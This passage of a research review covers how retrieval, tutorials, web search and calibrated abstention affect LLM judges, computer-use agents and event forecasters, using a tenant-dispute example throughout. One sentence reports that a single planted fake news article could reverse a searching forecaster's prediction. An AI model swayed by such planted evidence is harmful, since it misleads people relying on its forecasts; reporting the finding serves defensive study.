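### Papers or outcome records?

No experiment here tested the same judge with both papers and outcome records on the same questions, so the evidence for records is indirect, though fairly consistent. The large improvement in Wen and colleagues' system came with training on 6,000 known outcomes, which is another way of giving a model outcome records. Full papers also helped more than abstracts, most of which leave out the detailed results.

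But outcome records don't always help much. The past trials in CT Open improved predictions only slightly, probably because they matched the new case less closely than Wang and colleagues' experiments did. Those experiments on a given system all started from the same version of it, so little differed apart from the change itself, while two drug trials can differ in their patients, doses and length.

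For the tenant with the broken boiler, a general article about tenants' rights is like a research paper, and a list of heating disputes in the same city and their outcomes is like a set of experimental records. The list would probably be more useful, but it may not exist, because perhaps nobody records disputes that never reach court.

### Simulating a computer action before taking it

Computer-use agents are programs in which a language model looks at a screen and chooses what to click or type. Many of them can benefit from another kind of document, the tutorial, which describes what normally happens after each action. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, used tutorials to predict the consequences of possible actions. Their system, whose name stands for Retrieval-augmented World Model, works as follows:

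1. It rewrites the task as a clear search query and searches about 30,000 passages from software manuals and the website WikiHow. A language model ranks the results by relevance, and the system keeps the top five.
2. The model looks at the screen and proposes one or more actions. It removes any that amount to the same thing.
3. For each remaining action, the model uses the tutorials to describe the screens and further actions it expects to follow. This imagined sequence is called a rollout.
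4. The model compares the rollouts and ranks them by how much progress they make toward the goal.
5. The system carries out the action with the best rollout, looks at the new screen and returns to step 2.

In one task, the agent had to insert a screenshot from the desktop into a document at the cursor. It lost track of the cursor and got stuck without a tutorial, but when given one, it used the program's command for inserting an image, which kept the cursor in place.

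Mei and colleagues compared R-WoM with WebDreamer, an earlier system that also simulates the consequences of each action but does not use tutorials. WebDreamer scores each rollout separately for failure, progress or success, whereas R-WoM ranks the rollouts against each other.

### Predicting one step and planning a whole task

Before testing the full system, the team tested its parts. Models first picked which of two screens would follow an action. They then wrote a plan for a whole task, and another model checked whether the plan agreed with a tutorial.

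| Model | Picked the right next screen | Plan agreed, without retrieval | Plan agreed, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% |

The improvement in planning is large, but the test favours retrieval. The checking model compared each plan with a passage from the same tutorials that the retrieval system searched, and checked for details such as the exact text of buttons. A model could therefore do well by copying the tutorial, and a plan that worked in a different way could lose marks. There were also only 40 plans for each model, so a difference of five percentage points is two plans.

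### Do the agents finish more tasks?

Task success is a fairer measure because an action has to work on the actual screen. Mei and colleagues used tasks from OSWorld, a test that uses desktop programs, and WebArena, a test that uses websites. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Test and model | Plain agent | Retrieval only | Simulation only (WebDreamer) | Both (R-WoM) |
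|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 38.5 |
| WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.8 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

R-WoM did best in every row. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, retrieved tutorials alone did not improve the agent's score, and simulation without tutorials added less than 3 points, but R-WoM added 10 points. Tutorials may help a model more when it has to predict the result of each action than when it only chooses the next click. On WebArena, however, retrieved tutorials alone gave both Claude models more than half of R-WoM's gain.

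These models are old, but the advantage persisted with somewhat newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 59.1 percent of the OSWorld tasks as a plain agent, 62.1 percent with simulation alone and 67.8 percent with R-WoM.

Tutorials also made it worthwhile to simulate further ahead. WebDreamer's success rate stopped improving after about two simulated steps and then declined, while R-WoM's improved up to about three. Longer rollouts are risky because losses multiply from step to step, as they do across the stages of a search. The same risk applies when a judge predicts a chain of events for the tenant, from a missed payment to a notice to a court ruling.

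### How much of the gain comes from the tutorials?

Some of R-WoM's advantage over WebDreamer comes from ranking the rollouts instead of scoring them separately. When Mei and colleagues had R-WoM score each rollout separately, as WebDreamer does, its success rate on OSWorld fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. The drop is less than half of R-WoM's lead over WebDreamer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen, but almost all of its 2.5-point lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R-WoM also writes each rollout in one pass, while WebDreamer calls the model repeatedly. The comparisons don't include a version of R-WoM without tutorials, which would have isolated the tutorials' effect.

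Better evidence comes from a test that changed only the tutorials. R-WoM completed more tasks when a person picked the most relevant tutorial for each task than when it found the tutorials itself. Poor search results did little visible harm, because when retrieval failed, R-WoM still completed every task that WebDreamer had completed. The model's instruction to rely on its own knowledge if a tutorial didn't fit the screen may have helped.

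The samples were small. The main OSWorld test used 87 of the 361 available tasks, so R-WoM's 7-point lead over WebDreamer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet amounts to about six tasks. The team also chose tasks for which suitable tutorials existed, so the results show how much retrieval can help when such tutorials are available.

To test R-WoM on OSWorld tasks that had no such tutorials, a language model wrote about 1,300 new ones from recordings of agents doing other tasks. With these, R-WoM's success rate was about 3.5 points higher than the plain agent's for each of three Claude models. Retrieval alone added about 1 point or less. R-WoM's gain was much smaller than with official manuals, but it shows that records of past actions can partly replace a manual when nobody has written one.

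## How much does web search improve forecasts of events, and when does it hurt?

Public events supply far more test questions than drug trials or research ideas do. Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on whether something will happen, has settled more than 600,000 yes-or-no questions. Researchers can also compare a model's forecasts with market prices, which are strong forecasts themselves.

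In recent tests, good search has usually lowered a model's Brier score by 0.01 to 0.08. The gain depends heavily on the subject, and search makes forecasts worse on some subjects.

Models without web search leave plenty of room for improvement. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the text of each question. On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of yes answers, would have scored about 0.216. Some of the models' training data ran past June 2025, so this modest lead may come partly from outcomes in that data. Newer and more expensive Claude models did no better than the others, which suggests that a better model doesn't make up for missing information.

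### Why early tests found no benefit

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked models 1,000 questions that were still open, so a search could not leak the answers. It retrieved news with the fixed search that Halawi and colleagues designed. The table compares the same models and prompts with and without this news. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, every prompt in the table also included the crowd's current forecast.

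| Model | Brier score without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.139 |

All three models did worse with the news. On a smaller set of 200 questions, news helped GPT-4o slightly and hurt Claude slightly.

The scoring rule put forecasts made with news at a disadvantage. When a market question had not settled yet, Karger and colleagues scored the model by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. A model that copied the crowd forecast from its prompt would score almost perfectly unless the crowd's forecast later changed. If an article moved the model's forecast away from the crowd's, the model lost points, even if it later turned out to be right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because news also worsened Claude's Brier score from 0.169 to 0.184 on questions about data series, which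 had no crowd forecast to copy.

### A stronger search system

The main reply came in November 2025 from a team at the investment firm Bridgewater, in *AIA Forecaster*. The team argued that earlier researchers had used weak search, and that the market prices in their prompts had hidden its value by already summarising much of the news. Its own system works in four steps:

1. Ten agents independently research the question with agentic search, and each gives a probability.
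2. A supervisor model reads the agents' reasoning and identifies points of dispute, such as which base rate to use. It then searches for information that would settle them.
3. If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
4. A formula moves the result away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge.

The formula raises the odds to a fixed power:

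new odds = (old odds)^√3

A forecast of 0.85 becomes 0.95, and the 0.43 that the tenant's judge reached earlier would become 0.38. The correction helps only when the original forecast is on the right side of 0.5. If the system gives 0.6 to something that then doesn't happen, the correction raises the forecast to 0.67 and the squared error from 0.36 to 0.45.

On 498 forecasts from ForecastBench, a single agent had a Brier score of 0.118, the average of ten agents 0.114, and the complete system 0.108. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.111, too close to the system's score to tell which is more accurate. Adding the supervisor improved the average slightly, to 0.1125. A different supervisor that read the agents' forecasts but could not search scored 0.117, worse than the plain average. The supervisor's searches therefore seem to have helped, although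 the searching version also had the advantage of using the average when it was unsure.

Averaging and the correction for hedging would probably help a model without search too, so the complete system's lead over an ordinary model overstates the value of search.

### Weak search or visible prices?

To isolate search, the Bridgewater team removed the supervisor and the correction and compared two search services, each with fixed and agentic search.

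| Search | Brier score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 | – |
| Service B, three fixed queries | 0.1217 | 0.0013 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 | 0.0048 |
| Service A, three fixed queries | 0.1174 | 0.0056 |
| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |

The weakest version improved forecasts so little that testing it alone would have suggested, as Karger and colleagues concluded, that search made no real difference. The best version improved them seven times as much. The team suspects that service B's web pages contained little relevant information, whereas service A returned direct answers to questions. The best version could apparently also search the firm's own news archive, so other developers may not get the same result from a commercial service alone.

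The team's comparison of hidden and visible prices, mentioned earlier, covered the 76 forecasts that concerned prediction markets.

| | No search | Agentic search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.028 |

These results support the argument about weak search much better than the argument about prices. Showing the price reduced the gain from search by only about a tenth, so visible prices would not have hidden much of the benefit of a good search, though they could have hidden the small benefit of a weak one.

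Search also helped far more on these market questions than on the full set. Most of the other questions were generated from data series. One template is used for questions about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent, and there may be little news that helps answer them.

### A live test with a very large gain

The team also ran the system in August 2025 on markets that were still open, so the outcomes could not leak. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The market price scored 0.111.

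Without search, the system scored far worse than it would have by always answering 0.5, so it must often have been confidently wrong. Its training data was more than a year old, and questions that close within days often depend on very recent news. If the team left the correction for hedging on, it would have made the wrong forecasts even more extreme. The test is good evidence that search matters for short-term questions, but the size of the gain reflects the unaided system's poor performance as much as the benefit of search.

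Search can also add to what traders already know. In a separate test of 1,610 forecasts on heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A blend of the two, with about one third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106.

Searching widely can also expose a forecasting system to false evidence. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found that a system's many queries usually turned up a fake news article planted in the archive it searched, and that one such article could reverse its forecast.

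### Ten models at five dates

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) studied when search helps. They used 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, with 30 in each of five subjects. Ten models forecast each market at five dates between its opening and its close, with and without agentic search, making 15,000 forecasts in all. The models could not see the market price.

Lee and colleagues compared the models with the market by means of a skill score:

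skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means the model was as accurate as the market price at the time, and a positive score means it was more accurate. If the market's Brier score is 0.10 and the model's is 0.15, the skill score is −0.5.

Search raised every model's overall skill score, by 0.14 to 0.59, though no model beat the market overall. But in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, the model did better without search.

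| Share of the market's life that had passed | Average gain from search | Models that search hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 3 of 10 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 1 of 10 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 1 of 10 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 1 of 10 |
| 99% | 1.18 | 0 of 10 |

The skill score exaggerates how much more search helps as the event approaches, though it makes sense that search helps more once there is news to find. The gain in the table equals the improvement in the model's Brier score divided by the market's Brier score, and the market usually becomes more accurate closer to the event. If search improves a model's Brier score by 0.02 at every date, the gain in skill is 0.1 when the market scores 0.20 early on, but 1 when the market scores 0.02 on the last day.

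Tao and colleagues, who used ordinary Brier scores, found that search results improved forecasts at every stage of the last two weeks before an event, but the forecasts did not become more accurate as the event came closer.

Lee and colleagues also relied on a date filter to keep out later pages. Such filters leaked the answers to many questions in the tests described earlier, so leaks may have inflated the gains somewhat, but they can't explain why search made some forecasts worse.

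### Economics and politics

The effect of search also varied widely between subjects.

| Subject | Average change in skill score with search | Models that search helped |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Sports | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Finance | +0.07 | 5 of 10 |
| Science and technology | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Politics | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.2 had the worst result, in politics. Without search, its skill score was −0.005, so it was almost exactly as accurate as the market. With search, the score fell to −0.484, so its Brier score was nearly 50 percent higher than the market's.

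Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each subject has only 30 markets. The five forecasts of each market share one outcome, so they add less information than five separate questions would. The ten models also forecast the same markets, so a few surprising outcomes could have affected them all. The large gains in economics and sports are probably real. The average loss in politics is small enough to be chance, although the models in FABench also did slightly worse with search on geopolitics.

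The difference may be partly due to the kind of information on the web. Economic questions often concern a figure that a statistics office publishes on a known date, and search can find previous figures and economists' forecasts. Political news is full of threats, proposals and rumours, most of which come to nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the decisive information in politics is often private.

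Models may also gain less from search in politics. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics without any news.

### Facts help and hype hurts

*Hindcast* tested nine small and mid-sized open models on 216 prediction-market questions, with and without an archive of Reddit posts written before each forecast date. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine, including Qwen3-32B's, which fell from 0.234 to 0.179.

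Retrieval raised accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points when the agent found strong evidence, but accuracy fell by a median of about 1 point when it found none. The researchers kept only questions for which an automated check found strong support in the archive for the outcome that later happened. This choice favours retrieval, so the average gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

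Even on these questions, retrieval made entertainment forecasts worse, with a net loss of 31 correct answers across eight models. Nearly all of the questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. Without search, a model predicted that the song would probably fail, but with search it found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence that the song would succeed.

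Suppose 5 percent of such songs reach number one. A judge that always predicts 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.0475. If fans' posts lead it to predict 0.4 every time, its score worsens to 0.17. The posts may all be genuine and about the right song, but fans also write such posts about songs that fail.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports an even larger decline for a small model, whose Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250 when it retrieved news.

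Larger models also depend on what the search returns. Tao and colleagues gave a model the outcomes and had it sort the evidence for each forecast by which outcome it supported.

| Direction of the evidence | GPT-5.6 Terra | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the outcome | 0.133 | 0.137 |
| Mixed | 0.266 | 0.222 |
| Against the outcome | 0.387 | 0.313 |

The model was about as accurate as the market when the evidence pointed to the correct outcome, but less accurate when the evidence was mixed or misleading. A judge can't detect in advance that its evidence is misleading, but it can often detect that the evidence is mixed, which is a reason to keep its forecast closer to the base rate.

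Search improves forecasts most when someone has already published the deciding fact, though the task is then closer to looking up an answer than predicting one. One question was whether a new release would score above 90 on Metacritic, a site that averages critics' reviews. Scores above 90 appeared the day after release, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market probability was still below 0.5.

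### Does more searching help?

In the Kalshi test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of −0.81 when it made one to three searches, 0.11 when it made four to seven, and −0.12 when it made 13 or more. The model chose how often to search, so these scores don't show that seven searches is the right limit. It probably searched longest on the hardest questions. It may have searched least when the answer looked obvious. The market is usually close to certain on such questions, so even a small error produces a very low skill score.

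In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, to search better. They trained it on about 2,100 settled market questions and rewarded it for the accuracy of its final probability. During training, its searches fell from an average of 3.8 per question to 2.25, mostly because it stopped sooner when a query returned nothing useful. The average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

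Better searching can't fully explain why the gap shrank, because it shrank by a similar proportion in a version of the experiment without search. The model may mainly have learned to state more sensible probabilities. But the result shows that a model can search less without losing accuracy.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), giving models all the news since their last forecast, instead of only the latest item, didn't consistently improve their updates and often made them worse.

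### From public events to one person's action

None of these tests required a model to predict what would happen to a private person who followed advice. The tenant's dispute differs from a market question in several ways, most of which make search less useful.

The tenant's dispute leaves almost no public record, since nobody writes news stories about whether this landlord is preparing a court case, and the emails that would show it are private. The judge is like a forecaster on the first day of a Kalshi market, when search helped least. It can still find the ordinance, the court's procedures and perhaps the landlord's earlier cases. These are stable facts from official sources, more like economic data than political rumours. A single rule about deposits could change the whole forecast, so search may help a lot when the judge finds such a rule, and little or not at all otherwise.

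The tenant's judge also has no public forecast to use. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares four searching models' predictions for all 104 matches with the betting odds. The models' probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the odds, and no model had a better Brier score than the odds. Some of the apparent skill of searching models on public events may come from reading other people's forecasts.

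On Afifi and colleagues' 265 test questions, hiding the price worsened the Brier scores of four leading models by 0.055 to 0.075. Without the price, even with search, the best of the four scored 0.256 and the specially trained model scored 0.254. Neither did better than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25.

That may understate how much search can help, because the agents could make at most three web searches per question and the filter against later information sometimes removed useful pages. In June 2026, for example, the trained model had to predict whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two of the pages it tried to read, and one of its searches returned only one article, from August 2024. The model then reasoned about what Trump might do if he won the 2024 election. It gave a probability of 0.20, and no meeting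 took place, so it scored well even though much of its evidence was nearly two years old.

Unlike these forecasters, a judge of advice can question the person who asked for it. The tenant may know that the landlord has just lost a similar case, or has promised in writing to fix the boiler next week. Questioning the tenant could help more than another web search, but none of these experiments tested that.

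The last difference is that the Bridgewater team tested its system only on questions of the form "Will this happen by a certain date?" and left questions of the form "If this happens, what will follow?" for future work. A judge of advice needs to answer the second kind of question for each action the tenant could take. If search made every forecast too high by the same amount, the judge would still rank the actions correctly, but the errors are unlikely to be that even. Tenants who withhold rent and face eviction write posts and appear in news stories, while tenants who keep paying and call an inspector mostly do not. A judge that treats those stories as typical will overestimate the risk of withholding rent and barely change its forecast for the other action.

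## How much does search help a judge check facts, and when should it search or abstain?

The chatbot may support its advice to the tenant with factual claims, such as that the city lets tenants withhold rent when the heating fails. Checking such claims is the best-studied use of search by judges. Search usually helps, especially with facts that the judge didn't learn in training. But it takes time and money, and it can make verdicts worse, as it did for some political forecasts in Lee and colleagues' test. So a judge needs a rule for when to search and when to leave the verdict to a person.

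### Choosing between two answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave tools to judges that pick the better of two answers. A language model first decides which tools suit the answers: a fact checker that searches the web, a code runner, or a version of the code runner for mathematics. If no tool fits, an ordinary judge decides without tools.

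The fact checker splits each answer into single claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own. For example, it might rewrite "They have 14 days" as "Landlords in this city have 14 days to repair broken heating". It then searches the web for support for each claim, and the judge compares the results for the two answers.

To test the fact checker, the team had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of long factual answers and then added errors to one answer in each pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the answer without the added errors.

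| Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Short request to pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed instructions, including to write its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

Search raised the judge's score by 18 points with the short prompt but only 2 with the detailed one. Without search, switching to the detailed prompt added 15 points and cost much less than checking every claim. One possible reason is that GPT-4o had already learned many of the facts, and the detailed prompt was enough to make it use them. Human annotators without special expertise picked the right answer 77 percent of the time when they didn't call a tie.

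The other tools had mixed results. Running the code raised accuracy on hard programming problems from 38 to 72 percent for the judge with the detailed prompt. On hard arithmetic problems, the same judge without tools did better than every version with them. On chat and safety tasks, which the tools were not designed for, they lowered accuracy by up to about 2 points. In 9 of the 30 wrong verdicts the team inspected, the system had chosen the wrong tool. Sometimes it checked the facts in an answer when the better response was to refuse the request. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

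### Searching in a loop

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SAGE*, built a judge that checks one short answer at a time. It works in rounds:

1. The judge writes a search query. The first query uses only the question, so that it doesn't assume the answer is right.
2. It reads up to three snippets and summarises them.
3. It notes whether they support the answer, contradict it or leave it unsettled, and what information is missing.
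4. It uses these notes to write the next query.

After three rounds, the judge reads all its notes and marks the answer correct or incorrect. The 2025 version of *SAGE* called the system TALE.

The team compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three graduate researchers, who had reference answers. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

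Suppose the judge and the people each mark 70 percent of answers as correct. They would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of answers. If they actually agree on 79 percent, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

The table shows kappa for GPT-4o-mini judging its own answers. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one page.

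| Judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, raw snippets | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round with a summary and notes | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search gave about half the total gain on AmbigQA and nearly two thirds on HotpotQA. The rest came from taking notes and searching again. A fourth round made the verdicts worse, probably because the extra material was repetitive or irrelevant.

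The search service mattered too. With Tavily instead of Serper, the judge's kappa on HotpotQA was 0.36 after one search, slightly lower than without search. Three rounds of search raised it to 0.67, making up for most of the difference between the services.

Without search, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. One model answered that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the sitcom *Half & Half*, and judges without search accepted this. SAGE found that the singer was Melonie Daniels.

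Search helped most with recent facts. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes facts that change over time, search raised the judge's agreement with a GPT-4 grader by an average of 16 percentage points across nine pairs of answering model and judge. The grader was given the reference answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average gain was only about 1 point, and two of the nine pairs did slightly worse with search. All these models are old, and a newer judge's training data would cover more of the answers, though not the most recent ones.

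Badshah and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 15 of them, the judge had too little evidence. In another 32, the evidence was accurate but the judge reasoned badly from it, so more searching would not fix those cases.

The search loop takes 10 model calls and about 26 seconds per answer, while the judge without search takes one call and under 2 seconds. The loop costs roughly $0.004 per answer, far less than a human check, but a developer who needs millions of verdicts for training would want to avoid unnecessary searches.

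### What the judge needs to read

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) removed the search step and gave judges different material directly. This shows what a judge could gain if its search always found the right document.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A chatbot replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

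The team then gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had checked against a document. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with it. The benefit nearly disappeared on long documents. In one test of summaries, providing the source raised the score only from 0.689 to 0.700.

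A correct reference answer can be a poor substitute for the source. The table shows balanced accuracy on two tasks.

| Material given to the judge | News summaries | Short factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference answer only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

A factual question has one right answer, so a reference answer helps the judge. But two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the judge marked true sentences as errors because the reference summary didn't mention them. Advice is more like a summary, so if the tenant's judge found a reference answer on a housing website, it might mark down a good reply for recommending something else.

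The wrong source also does harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a document for a different question, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one.

The judge needed only a small part of the right source. With the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, it found 91 percent of the marked errors, compared with 93 percent with the full text. It also made slightly more false complaints. Requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss in errors found.

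False complaints matter more when a system acts on them. In another experiment, models revised their own answers after reading a judge's report. The original answers met 84 percent of the requirements in their instructions. This fell to 70 percent when the judge had not seen the instructions, and rose to 88 percent when it had. Telling the models to revise without a report raised it from 84 to 87 percent. A developer who uses a judge to improve advice should check how often its complaints are right, as well as how many errors it finds.

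### Advice can be accurate and still turn out badly

Researchers do not seem to have tested a judge that searches on advice. In the closest studies, judges score medical answers without searching. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of 11 criteria. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), it is still unclear whether a judge can match clinicians in deciding if an answer to a patient is complete.

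A claim-by-claim check also fails to catch missing information. Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant that the city allows withholding rent when the heating fails, that the tenant must first complain in writing, and that the landlord has missed the repair deadline. All three claims are true, so the fact checker flags nothing. But the tenant follows the advice and is sued, because the chatbot didn't mention depositing the rent with the court.

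A false claim can also be harmless. If the letter to the landlord cites the wrong section of the ordinance, the landlord may still fix the boiler the next day. An outcome judge needs accurate facts, but it also has to work out which ones matter, which are missing and how the landlord is likely to react.

### Answer, search or abstain

Not every claim needs a search, and some remain unclear after one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether an automated judge can recognise when it has too little basis for a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calculates the judge's uncertainty and sets limits on it using past cases with known answers, rather than leaving the judge to decide whether it has enough basis.

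The judge says whether an answer is true or false. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True", its uncertainty is

U = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

U is 0 when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 0.5. It is 0.20 when p is 0.95 (or 0.05) and 0.67 when p is 0.6. Calculating U requires the model's word probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

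The rule uses two thresholds, t₁ for verdicts from memory and t₂ for verdicts after a search:

| Uncertainty from memory | Uncertainty after a search | Action |
|---|---|---|
| At most t₁ | No search | Give the verdict from memory |
| Above t₁ | At most t₂ | Give the verdict reached after the search |
| Above t₁ | Above t₂ | Abstain and pass the case to a person |

Suppose t₁ is 0.25 and t₂ is 0.40, and the judge is checking whether the city gives landlords 14 days to repair heating. From memory, it gives "True" a probability of 0.6, so U is 0.67 and it searches. If the results raise the probability to 0.93, U falls to 0.25 and the judge answers. If they raise it only to 0.8, U is 0.50 and it abstains.

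The weakness of this rule is that a confident mistake never triggers a search. One judge in the study agreed from memory that Steve Carell had voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this well documented. Search results showed that Johnny Depp had voiced the character. A stricter t₁ reduces such errors but sends more cases to search.

### The error rate among accepted verdicts

A developer first chooses the maximum share of accepted verdicts that may be wrong, such as 10 percent. The developer then sets the thresholds to stay within that limit on a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers.

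For any pair of thresholds, let m be the number of verdicts the rule accepts on the calibration set and w the number of those that are wrong. The observed error rate is w / m, but it could be low by luck. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound allows for this. It is the true error rate R at which a result this good or better would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

P(w or fewer errors in m verdicts, if the true error rate is R) = 0.05

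Spreadsheets and statistics programs can solve this with the inverse of the beta distribution:

upper bound = BetaInv(0.95; w + 1, m − w)

With 200 accepted verdicts and 10 errors, the observed error rate is 5 percent and the upper bound is BetaInv(0.95; 11, 190), or about 8.3 percent. If the true rate were 8.3 percent, 200 verdicts would contain about 17 errors on average, and 10 or fewer would occur one time in 20. The thresholds therefore meet a 10 percent target but not a 5 percent one.

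To meet a 5 percent target with 200 accepted verdicts, the judge could make at most 4 errors. A larger calibration set brings the upper bound on the error rate closer to the observed rate, but never below it. With 100 errors in 2,000 verdicts, the observed rate is 5 percent and the bound is still about 5.9 percent.

### Choosing the two thresholds

To choose the thresholds, the system runs the judge on every calibration case both with and without search. It then tries every pair of thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts while its bound stays within the target. Here are three invented pairs and a 10 percent target:

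| t₁ | t₂ | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 260 | 20 | 7.7% | 11.0% |

The system would choose the middle pair. The loosest pair also has an observed error rate below 10 percent, but the risk that its true rate is above 10 percent is too high.

### How many verdicts could the judge give?

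Badshah and colleagues tested four small open models as judges on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. They used half of each set for calibration and the other half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. For each search, the system used the question itself as the query and gave the judge three snippets.

The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed when judging its own answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the judge gives a verdict instead of abstaining. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, and PopQA contains questions about people and things that are often obscure.

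| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from memory | 71% | 54% | 44% | 58% |
| Accuracy with search | 84% | 79% | 88% | 76% |
| Coverage at a 20% target, memory only | 59% | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| Coverage at a 20% target, full rule | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
| Error rate at a 20% target, full rule | 16% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Coverage at a 10% target, full rule | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |

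The average error rates stayed within the 20 percent target, but that is loose for a judge of advice. With a 10 percent target, the judge abstained on nearly all the NQ-Open and HotpotQA questions. With a 5 percent target, it answered 12 percent of the TriviaQA questions and almost no others.

Answers from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, were harder to judge. Search raised the same judge's accuracy by only 3 to 16 points, and coverage at the 20 percent target fell to about 47 percent on both NQ-Open and HotpotQA.

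Part of the extra coverage came from asking the judge again with a different prompt, rather than from the search results. As a control, the team ran the second step with its usual prompt but left the space for search results empty. At the 20 percent target, this raised coverage on HotpotQA from 5 to 57 percent, compared with 74 percent when the results were included. The second prompt alone therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain on HotpotQA, and for a little over half on TriviaQA. These results, like those of Findeis and colleagues, suggest that developers should try a better prompt before paying for searches.

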